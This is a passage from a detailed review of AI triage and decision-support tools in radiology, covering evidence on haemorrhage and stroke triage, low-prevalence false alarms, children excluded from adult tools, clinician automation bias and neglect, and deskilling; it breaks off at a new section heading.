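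Gains tend to look larger in simulations. The review cites another simulation, also of chest X-rays, in which the average delay for critical findings fell from 11.2 to 2.7 days. An 11-day delay leaves far more room for improvement than an emergency queue does, so the result is weak evidence of the gains possible in a department that reports most scans within an hour or two.

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024) is one of the more informative studies of AI triage for haemorrhage. Cody Savage and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham followed their own radiology department's adoption of a triage and notification system. The study covered nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021 and a tool from Aidoc, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. The trade publication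 reports that radiologists' accuracy fell with the tool and that average report times for scans with a haemorrhage rose. Savage and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that the tool improved neither. The study covered a single centre, but the researchers measured what happened in ordinary work, which a retrospective test of the software's accuracy cannot do.

Other hospitals have had better experiences. In *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*, Yee reports on a 2022 study from the University Hospital of Basel, where Muhannad Seyam and colleagues concluded that a haemorrhage tool appeared to improve emergency workflow. In a 2025 study of routine practice, Kim, Jang and Oh found that radiologists' daily reading order changed considerably after their hospital introduced a haemorrhage tool. Radiologists reached scans with an acute haemorrhage sooner, and their diagnostic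 performance did not decline. Moving a scan up the queue is only a step towards an earlier report, though, and the time saved depends on the length of the queue.

Queue length may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. An emergency department that already treats every head CT as urgent has few routine scans for a flagged one to overtake. In February 2025, the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published opposing opinion pieces on worklist triage, summarised in Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*. Supporters argued that automation could remove delays and catch subtle findings that radiologists might miss under pressure. Opponents replied that long worklists have become less common and pointed to the lack of a speed gain for haemorrhage. Both sides could be right about different hospitals, because a trauma centre with 20 unread scans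 at midnight has much more to gain than a small hospital where the radiologist is rarely more than two scans behind.

A study that compares report times before and after a hospital adopts a tool can also overstate or understate the tool's effect. If the hospital hires another night radiologist in the same year, report times may fall for reasons unrelated to the software. If the number of scans grows, a useful tool may appear to do nothing. Reporting the times for flagged and unflagged scans separately would help distinguish these effects. Triage should shorten report times for flagged scans and lengthen them slightly for unflagged ones, while an extra radiologist should shorten both.

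There is much less evidence that patients end up healthier. At the 2021 European Congress of Radiology, Daniel Raskin and colleagues from Sheba Medical Center in Israel presented a comparison of patients with a haemorrhage in the year before and the year after their hospital adopted a triage tool. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) reported that mortality, readmissions and disability were all lower in the second year. The study is not enough to support that headline, because it was retrospective and came from one hospital, so a change in treatment, staffing or the severity of the bleeds could have produced some or all of the difference.

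At the same congress four years later, Stephan Romeijn and colleagues presented a review of the haemorrhage tools with a CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a device in the European Union. They found 19 publications, 11 of them about a single product, and none about two of the products, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases*. Fifteen of the publications measured diagnostic accuracy, and only two used European data. The reviewers judged that the effect on workflow and treatment outcomes was unclear. According to the 2026 review of neurovascular tools, the effect on patients' outcomes also remains uncertain for stroke, where most studies report intervals such as the time from arrival to the start of clot removal.

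A shorter interval still has value, because a treating doctor cannot act on a report until it is written. How much it helps depends on what the doctor does with the time. Reversing a blood thinner 12 minutes earlier might limit a growing bleed, but may change nothing for a small, stable bleed that needs only observation.

### The accuracy paradox

Triage AI can also fail because radiologists come to regard it as useless. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for detecting large vessel occlusion that a single tertiary hospital used on CT angiography in its emergency department from 1 to 27 September 2021. Two of the 48 patients had an occlusion, and the tool flagged both. Its specificity was 92%, so by these measures it worked as advertised. But only 33% of its flags were correct. Radiologists saw it as inaccurate,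 and the hospital removed it.

The manufacturer had reported positive predictive values of 95 to 98%, so the radiologists had reason to expect better. Those values came from groups in which 45.0 to 62.2% of patients had an occlusion, compared with 4.1% at the hospital. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%, the positive predictive value is 91 to 95% at the manufacturer's prevalence and about 35% at the hospital's, so the difference in prevalence explains nearly all of the gap.

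Scaringi and colleagues attribute the rejection to what they call the accuracy paradox, in which users think an accurate tool is inaccurate because the condition is rare and most flags are therefore false. They treat it as a special case of the base rate fallacy, which means judging evidence without considering how common the condition is. Statisticians often use "accuracy paradox" for a related problem, which the same 48 patients illustrate. Software that never flagged anyone would have been right about 46 of them, or 96%, but would have missed both occlusions.

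There were few false alarms. Two correct flags and a predictive value of 33% imply about six flags, four of them false, or roughly one false alarm a week. If each scan took ten minutes to read, each false alarm would have delayed the scans it overtook by ten minutes. These delays seem small compared with the benefit if the tool led to earlier treatment for the two severe strokes it found. But if the stroke team was already looking at every such scan within minutes, the hospital lost little by removing the tool.

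The tool's reported sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain because it rests on only two patients. Scaringi and colleagues note that it exceeded the manufacturer's figure, but two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true sensitivity as low as 16%. The point about predictive value is better supported because it follows from the low prevalence. The psychological explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from a retrospective analysis and describe it only as likely.

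They recommend showing radiologists a tool's expected false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong, calculated for the prevalence in their own practice. At this hospital, that would have meant telling them in advance that two of every three flags would be wrong. Such a warning takes almost no effort and might keep radiologists from abandoning a useful tool, but it could also give them a reason to open flagged scans less promptly, which would defeat the purpose of triage.

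### Children in an adult queue

Triage AI has in effect a sensitivity of zero for patients it does not cover, so their scans can only lose places in the reading queue. Children are the clearest example. Marla Sammer, a paediatric radiologist who chairs the American College of Radiology's working group on AI for children, wrote in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (August 2022) that US regulators had not cleared any triage, detection or diagnosis tool for use in children. She also passed on anecdotes from hospitals that ran triage AI only on adults. In at least a couple of instances, staff had taken a missing flag on a child's scan to mean that the software had found nothing abnormal, when it had not analysed the scan.

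This mistake can happen at many hospitals because they treat adults and children together. A study cited in the American College of Radiology's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022) found that just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals. If the fourth scan in the nine-scan example is a child's, it waits 80 minutes even if the tool makes no mistakes on the adult scans.

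*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for hospitals from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes such a delay in an appendix. In the case study, a busy general hospital uses triage AI to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with an intracranial haemorrhage has a scan during a busy shift. The tool does not cover children, so the scan gets no priority. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming the AI will flag it. Adults and children share one list, which makes the child's scan hard to pick out, and the radiologist finds it several hours later.

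The guidance does not make clear whether this case is real. The College introduces it as "a hypothetical illustration", but later in the same appendix refers to it as "an anonymised clinical example" included to show the risks. The case may be based on a real incident, perhaps with altered details. It is safest to treat the case as a realistic scenario and not as evidence that a particular child came to harm.

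The software in this scenario works as designed throughout. The College labels the case "misclassification", although the tool never classified the scan, and an audit of its accuracy in adults would have found nothing wrong. The harm occurs because the radiographer assumes the software will alert the radiologist and so says nothing. Before the hospital bought the tool, a radiographer who saw blood on a child's scan would presumably have phoned the radiologist. The radiologist had no way of knowing that this easy human check was no longer happening.

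The hospital in the case study keeps the tool for adults and changes the worklist so that every child's head CT goes to the top, whether or not it looks abnormal. Staff don't have to remember which patients the tool covers. Each normal scan of a child now delays the waiting adults by one reading, but this is probably acceptable in a general hospital that scans few children. The College also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to the radiologist, or check that the AI has given the scan the right priority.

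The Royal College also writes that its American counterpart warned the public in 2022 about an AI tool that failed to detect an intracranial haemorrhage in a child. In that case the software would have analysed the scan and missed the bleed, which is a different failure from never analysing the scan. The American College of Radiology's warning, *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022), presents only a "case scenario" and says that hospitals must anticipate delays for children, so the claim that a tool missed a particular child's bleed rests on the Royal College's account.

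Extending the tools to children would remove part of the problem. In *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Cavallo, Sher and colleagues ran a haemorrhage tool cleared for adults on head CTs of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites. Its sensitivity across 1,996 scans was 94.2% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), which is within the range published for adults but means it missed about one bleed in 17. The scans dated from 2017 to 2022, so the study measured accuracy and not waiting times, and it left out children under six. If a hospital used the tool on patients aged six and over, younger children would wait behind flagged older children as well as flagged adults. Sammer, one of the study's authors, asks what happens to the patients whom triage leaves out. A hospital can begin to find out by checking, as the American College of Radiology advises, whether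 report times for children get worse when only adults' scans go through triage.

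## When clinicians defer to wrong AI output

The radiographer in the Royal College of Radiologists' case study trusted software that had never analysed the child's scan. In more typical cases of deference, the software analyses the scan but gets it wrong, and a clinician who could have noticed the error accepts the result.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from earlier automation research to separate two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong output. If the tool outlines a harmless calcification on the CT of the woman who fell and the trainee reports it as a bleed, the emergency doctor may stop a blood thinner she needs. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. If she has a thin bleed that the tool did not mark and the trainee reports a normal brain, she may go home still taking the blood thinner.

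A trainee who misses a bleed on an unflagged scan might have missed it without the software too, so not every such miss is an omission error. To identify omission errors, researchers need the same people to read the same images with and without AI. The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology did not make this comparison.

### How a wrong result gets past a reader

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A trainee who sees the AI's outline on a CT before looking at the brain starts by assuming the outlined spot is blood, and then has to find reasons against it. If there is no flag, the trainee starts by assuming the scan is probably normal.

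Whether the trainee abandons that first idea depends partly on how hard it is to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance, Sánchez (2026) uses this to explain why AI has helped doctors more in some settings than in others. AI has improved detection in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot that the doctor can inspect quickly. In a trial outside imaging, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that the physicians could not tell when the model was right, because checking a finished diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this. If the hypothesis is correct, ambiguous findings on a scan are the dangerous ones, because a trainee can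 reject a mark on an obvious calcification in seconds but has no quick test for a smudge that could be either blood or motion blur.

Some radiologists follow AI output they don't believe. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025) reports comments from nine radiologists who had used a tool that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that AI findings unsettle referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. Better image-reading skills would not help in these cases, because the radiologist has already read the image correctly.

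Omission errors depend more on where a reader looks and when the search ends. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality. If software outlines a wrist fracture, a reader may report it and overlook a second fracture nearby. A reader may also stop searching early when the software marks nothing. Many radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the manufacturer had tuned its tool for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

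Readers can also miss something large while concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules without AI. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. A misplaced AI mark might similarly hold a reader's attention.

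AI output can also make readers more certain without changing their interpretation, which gives them less reason to look again. In a June 2026 study outside emergency imaging, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

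### Wrong suggestions and false flags

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which used breast imaging rather than emergency scans. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

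| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a department that looked only at those cases could not have seen how differently they would respond to an error. The gap between performance with correct and incorrect suggestions narrowed with experience, from about 60 points to 37. But experience may protect mainly against false alarms. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, radiologists at every level of experience were equally susceptible when a suggestion wrongly downgraded a finding.

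The experiment included no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the two columns compare different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, the radiologists would have done somewhat worse on them anyway. That is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap, but the table does not measure how much the suggestions reduced accuracy.

As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were also wrong far more often (30%) than those of tools that hospitals use. Rarer errors would do less harm overall. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong once in 20 cases, their overall accuracy would be 76.7% instead of 79.7%. But people who rarely see errors have less reason to stay alert, so they might defer even more. A department might also not notice a three-point loss, although it would fall entirely on the few patients whose scans the software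 got wrong.

Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 MR angiograms, which show the brain's arteries, both with and without a commercial AI tool for finding aneurysms, with at least four weeks between the two readings. The tool had placed at least one false mark on half of the scans. The researchers first showed the readers five examples in which the tool was right, then told them to look at its marks before the original images, an order that favors anchoring.

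The three least experienced readers, all residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology, changed their minds the most. Without AI, they rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With the AI's marks on screen, they gave that rating to only 7. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the three neuroradiologists stayed at 19. With only three readers in each group, the neuroradiologists' result is weak evidence that false marks don't sway specialists.

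The residents also gained the most from the tool. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the drop was not statistically significant. For the 30 falsely marked spots, they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9, but no additional catheter angiograms, which are invasive and can cause complications. Many hospitals would accept extra MRI scans in exchange for finding about 45% more aneurysms. However, the residents were reading outpatient scans, whereas a false flag on an emergency scan can lead to treatment within the hour.

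### Disease the AI did not mark

Unlike a false flag, a missing flag doesn't direct the reader to a place to check. The clearest evidence on missing flags comes from another mammography experiment. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to Sánchez. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

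The eye tracking helps to show where the error arose. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that the AI output had changed how they searched, so some may never have properly considered the cancer. If they had stared at each cancer and then dismissed it, the problem would have been their judgement.

Unlike the Dratsch experiment, this one compared the same readers on the same cases, but it was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The experiment measured a fall in *r*, which in the formula for team sensitivity is the chance that a reader finds disease the tool missed. If the tool has 90% sensitivity, a 32-point fall in *r* would lower team sensitivity by about three points.

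The same fall may not happen with head CTs. Screening readers usually know little about the people whose images they read, but the radiologist reading the woman's scan may know from the order that she is drowsy and takes a blood thinner, which is a strong reason to keep searching.

### Fractures and chest X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied images closer to emergency work. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed a fracture or other abnormality. The participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's verdict and its stated confidence. The researchers wanted to know how people handle a poor tool, so they used one that had done well in laboratory testing but was right on only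 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| All examinations | +4.4 points | +7.5 points |

Average accuracy improved even though the tool was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. A hospital that measured only the overall average would conclude that the tool helped and might not look for the errors it caused. Among the students, accuracy on abnormal examinations fell by 3.4 points, so their overall gain came from the normal ones. The tool's stated confidence did not protect against errors either, since it reported 99.3% confidence in a wrong verdict on one abnormal examination.

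There is good reason to be very cautious about these numbers. The participants' unaided accuracy was about 52% on a yes-or-no question, which is close to guessing. They answered in 2021, most of them on a phone or home computer, and only three of the 94 had a diagnostic workstation. People who could see the images clearly would have been better able to rely on their own judgement, and might have lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong. Students and qualified staff did not differ significantly in accuracy, but students reported changing their minds significantly more often, after 33% of verdicts compared with 19% for qualified staff.

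In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study from July 2026, emergency doctors read 20 simulated chest X-ray cases before and after seeing AI output. Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, which the paper interprets as a sign that experience alone is not a sufficient safeguard. It also argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from a wrong one, citing a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues for the risk from wrong alerts. But the specialists' large gain means that they too changed many answers after seeing the output, so wrong output might also have swayed them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for sonographers, cites evidence that clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice on chest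 X-rays.

The older results indicate the direction of the effect in emergency imaging but not its size. Wrong output swayed readers of mammograms, brain angiograms and limb X-rays, and in all three experiments it swayed the least experienced most. It probably also sways some trainees reading head CTs at night. But the measured losses range from about 4 to 60 points, depending on how often the AI is wrong, how ambiguous the images are and what else the reader knows. None of these experiments used emergency head CTs. The Alabama study of a haemorrhage triage tool did, in ordinary hospital work, and found no improvement in radiologists' accuracy, but it was not designed to show whether deference was the reason.

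### Explanations and training

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a randomised study that tested whether showing clinicians how an AI reached its result helps when its predictions are systematically biased. A systematically biased tool repeats the same kind of mistake. A haemorrhage tool, for example, might take every old scar in the brain for fresh blood. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points from their baseline, and AI-generated explanations did not remove the harm. Because the study had a baseline, it gives a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice than the mammography experiment does, and the loss is much smaller.

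In imaging, the usual explanation is a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. It doesn't show whether the software interpreted those parts correctly. If a tool mistakes a calcification for blood, an accurate heatmap will highlight the calcification, and a trainee who already suspects bleeding may take this as confirmation. A heatmap is little help with an omission error, because the software found nothing to highlight.

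Many heatmaps are inaccurate. The same review cites a test on chest X-rays in which some methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for locating disease, where 1 is perfect. Sánchez adds that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping readers spot errors.

Experiments with readers have also been discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In the limb X-ray study, Rainey and colleagues found that participants' accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, and rose to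 72% only once they also saw the AI's verdict.

Teaching clinicians about AI is another possible defence. Sánchez describes a trial outside imaging with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Researchers gave half of them language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not fully protect them, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

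Clinicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A trainee who accepts a wrong AI flag might just as readily accept a wrong opinion from a senior colleague, though the colleague can answer questions about it.

### Time pressure

Clinicians who read scans at night have little time to question an AI's flag, so time pressure may make them more likely to defer to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues tested this effect in pathology. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on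 about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. Even so, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had the AI.

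The rate must be higher than 7% among experts who were right at first and then saw a wrong AI estimate, because the 560 also include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. But people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals could be ordinary inconsistency near the threshold.

Time pressure did not change how often this happened. There were 19 reversals among 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. In the reversed cases, the errors in the final estimates appeared larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 cases in each group, and the errors varied so widely within each group that the difference could be due to chance.

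There is better evidence that hurried experts leaned more on the AI. The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved from the first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Reliance measures how far a pathologist moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, where 0 means keeping the first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. For example, if the pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, a final answer of 30% gives a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but modest increase. In this example, that increase would move the final answer about one percentage point closer to the AI's.

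Moving halfway towards a second opinion can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a trainee's confidence after seeing a flag is a poor guide to whether the flag is right.

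A ten-second countdown only partly reproduces the pressure of a night shift, which comes from unread scans, phone calls and fatigue. The researchers acknowledge that time constraints in clinical practice usually come from the number of cases. Their experiment makes it plausible that a hurried radiologist gives AI output somewhat more weight, but it does not provide an estimate of how many more wrong diagnoses would result.

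### Deference over time

Each of these experiments measures how people perform with the AI's output on screen. Clinicians who rely on a tool for months may also get worse at working without it, which is known as deskilling. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, on colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas (benign growths that can turn into cancer).

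Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark suspected adenomas during colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool came into routine use, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

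Sánchez rightly treats the result as an early signal. The researchers did not randomise anyone, so the fall in detection could reflect a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients. The mix could differ because, once a centre has an AI tool, doctors may choose to work without it mainly in certain kinds of patients. A group of doctors who never received the tool would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

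Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have grown used to having the tool's help and paid less attention when it was off. The difference matters to a hospital because attention might recover within days of withdrawing a tool, while lost skill would require retraining. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that the same thing happens to radiologists.

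If relying on AI weakens clinicians' ability to read scans, the loss would be hard to see in an emergency department, because on most nights the tool would be running and would make up for some of it. The harm would appear when clinicians had to read a scan without the tool because the software was down, it rejected the scan, or the patient was a child it did not cover.

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* raises the concern that triage alerts take away trainees' chance to evaluate images without a hint. A trainee who opens a flagged head CT already knows that it may contain a bleed, and practises confirming a suspicion instead of searching the whole brain for an unknown problem. The review also raises the concern that software that suggests diagnoses could keep trainees from learning to work through the alternatives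 themselves.

These arguments are reasonable, but the review includes no measurements of how well such trainees later read without AI. The residents in the aneurysm study found every aneurysm with the tool's help, but nobody tested whether months of using it would improve or weaken their unaided reading. A fair test would randomly assign some trainees to see AI flags before their own reading and others to see them afterwards, then assess both groups without AI several months later.

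Trainees who see AI flags only after committing to a reading might well learn faster than trainees do now. If they miss a finding overnight, a correct flag shows them the miss within seconds, rather than in the morning when a senior radiologist reviews the scan. Triage AI makes this hard to arrange because it moves flagged scans to the top of the list, which reveals the flag before the trainee opens the scan.

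## When clinicians ignore or override AI output

A trainee who commits to a reading before seeing the AI's output still has to decide what to do when the two disagree. In experiments with deliberately wrong output, many clinicians gave the software too much weight, but clinicians can also give it too little. If the trainee reads the head CT of the woman who fell as normal and dismisses the software's correct flag for a bleed, the patient doesn't benefit from the flag.

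An override is a final reading that contradicts the AI output. Judging whether clinicians override a tool too often requires a standard for how much a flag from the tool should change a clinician's judgment.

### How much a flag should count

Bayes' rule provides the standard. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose the trainee looks at the woman's scan and puts the chance of a bleed at 20%. The odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The flag then changes them as follows:

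posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the flag appears in patients with a bleed than in patients without one. It equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the haemorrhage tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 18 gives posterior odds of 4.5, or an 82% probability of a bleed.

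Automation neglect is revising the probability by less than the AI flag warrants. One way to express it is to raise the flag's likelihood ratio to a power between 0 (ignoring the flag) and 1 (giving it full weight). With a likelihood ratio of 18, a trainee who gives the flag half weight uses the square root, about 4.2, and reaches a probability of only 51%.

| Suspicion before the AI result | After a flag, full weight | After a flag, half weight | After no flag, full weight |
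|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 51% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 81% | 10% |

In the top row, a reader who starts with a 2% probability that the finding is present and weighs the flag correctly will still conclude that the flag is probably false, so dismissing flags isn't always neglect.

The ratio of 18 applies only if the flag is independent of the evidence the trainee has already used. Suppose the trainee's 20% suspicion comes from a bright spot that could be blood or a calcification. The software examines the same spot and can make the same mistake. It may flag only 5% of all healthy patients but 30% of those with a spot like this one. For patients with such a spot, the ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, and the probability of a bleed is 43%. A trainee who gives the flag full weight greatly overestimates that probability, and one who gives it half weight overestimates it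 slightly.

A missing flag loses value in the same way. If the tool detects only half of the bleeds that look this faint, a missing flag should lower the trainee's suspicion from 20% to about 12%, not 3%. If the trainee is suspicious because the order lists drowsiness and a blood thinner, that evidence overlaps much less with the software's result, because the software did not receive the order.

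### The weight radiologists give to AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much weight radiologists give to AI output. The current version of the paper dates from August 2026, but the experiment is older. One of its two trial registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), lists dates from January to May 2022. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model for chest X-rays published in 2019.

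The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw some X-rays alone, some with AI output, some with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and some with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI output was also a probability, based only on the image. In two of the three versions of the experiment, with 68 radiologists, the same person read the same patient's X-ray with and without AI, so the researchers could calculate how much the output changed each radiologist's answers.

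Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers by estimating the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. The study therefore measures agreement with an expert panel, which may be wrong. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white area where the lung should contain air, as in pneumonia) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

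The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its output, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they did not ignore it. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with a separate weight for each source of information:

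log posterior odds = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI output + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, which is strong automation neglect. With these weights, the trainee in the head CT example would raise their probability estimate from 20% to about 38% after a flag.

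The radiologists also treated the AI output as if it were independent of their own reading, a mistake that can do harm. Underweighting alone does not explain the results. On this model, a reader who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but by too little, so the AI can only help. Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% probability. That alone is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who already sees a striking opacity should expect a much higher number from software analyzing the same image, so 30% may be a reason to lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI output as independent evidence would raise the estimate instead.

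The researchers sorted the readings by the mistake that ignoring the overlap would cause.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares of readings. The average effect of zero combines a large benefit in a quarter of readings with smaller losses in the rest. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it gave a finding a probability in the middle range.

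The weight of 0.26 makes the radiologists' shortfall look larger than it was. It applies to the full likelihood ratio, and the correct weight on that ratio is below 1 when the reader and the AI share errors. In the bright-spot example, the correct weight would be about 0.38. When the researchers instead assumed that radiologists allowed for these shared errors, they estimated a weight of 0.53. That model fitted the data less well, but it also suggests that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

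Whether neglect of the AI's flag changes a patient's care depends on the reader's initial suspicion. The participants' decisions implied that a typical radiologist considered a false positive half as bad as a missed finding, which means acting once the probability passes one in three. If the initial suspicion is 20% and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, a reader acts whether they give the flag full or half weight. If the initial suspicion is 10%, full weight raises the probability to 67% and half weight raises it to only 32%, so a reader who gives the flag half weight leaves a probable bleed out of the report.

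The log-odds formula may poorly describe how people respond to a flag that comes without a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation that the person was "more likely" over or under 21. Two other models predicted the participants' answers better than log-odds weighting did. Participants barely changed their answers when the AI confirmed a strong opinion, and changed them most when it contradicted one. These patterns appeared whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was. The participants weren't clinicians reading scans, but the AI's two-way output resembles a triage flag more closely than CheXpert's probabilities do. If radiologists behave similarly, a flag will most affect the readers who were surest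 that the scan was normal.

### Assigning X-rays to a radiologist or to AI

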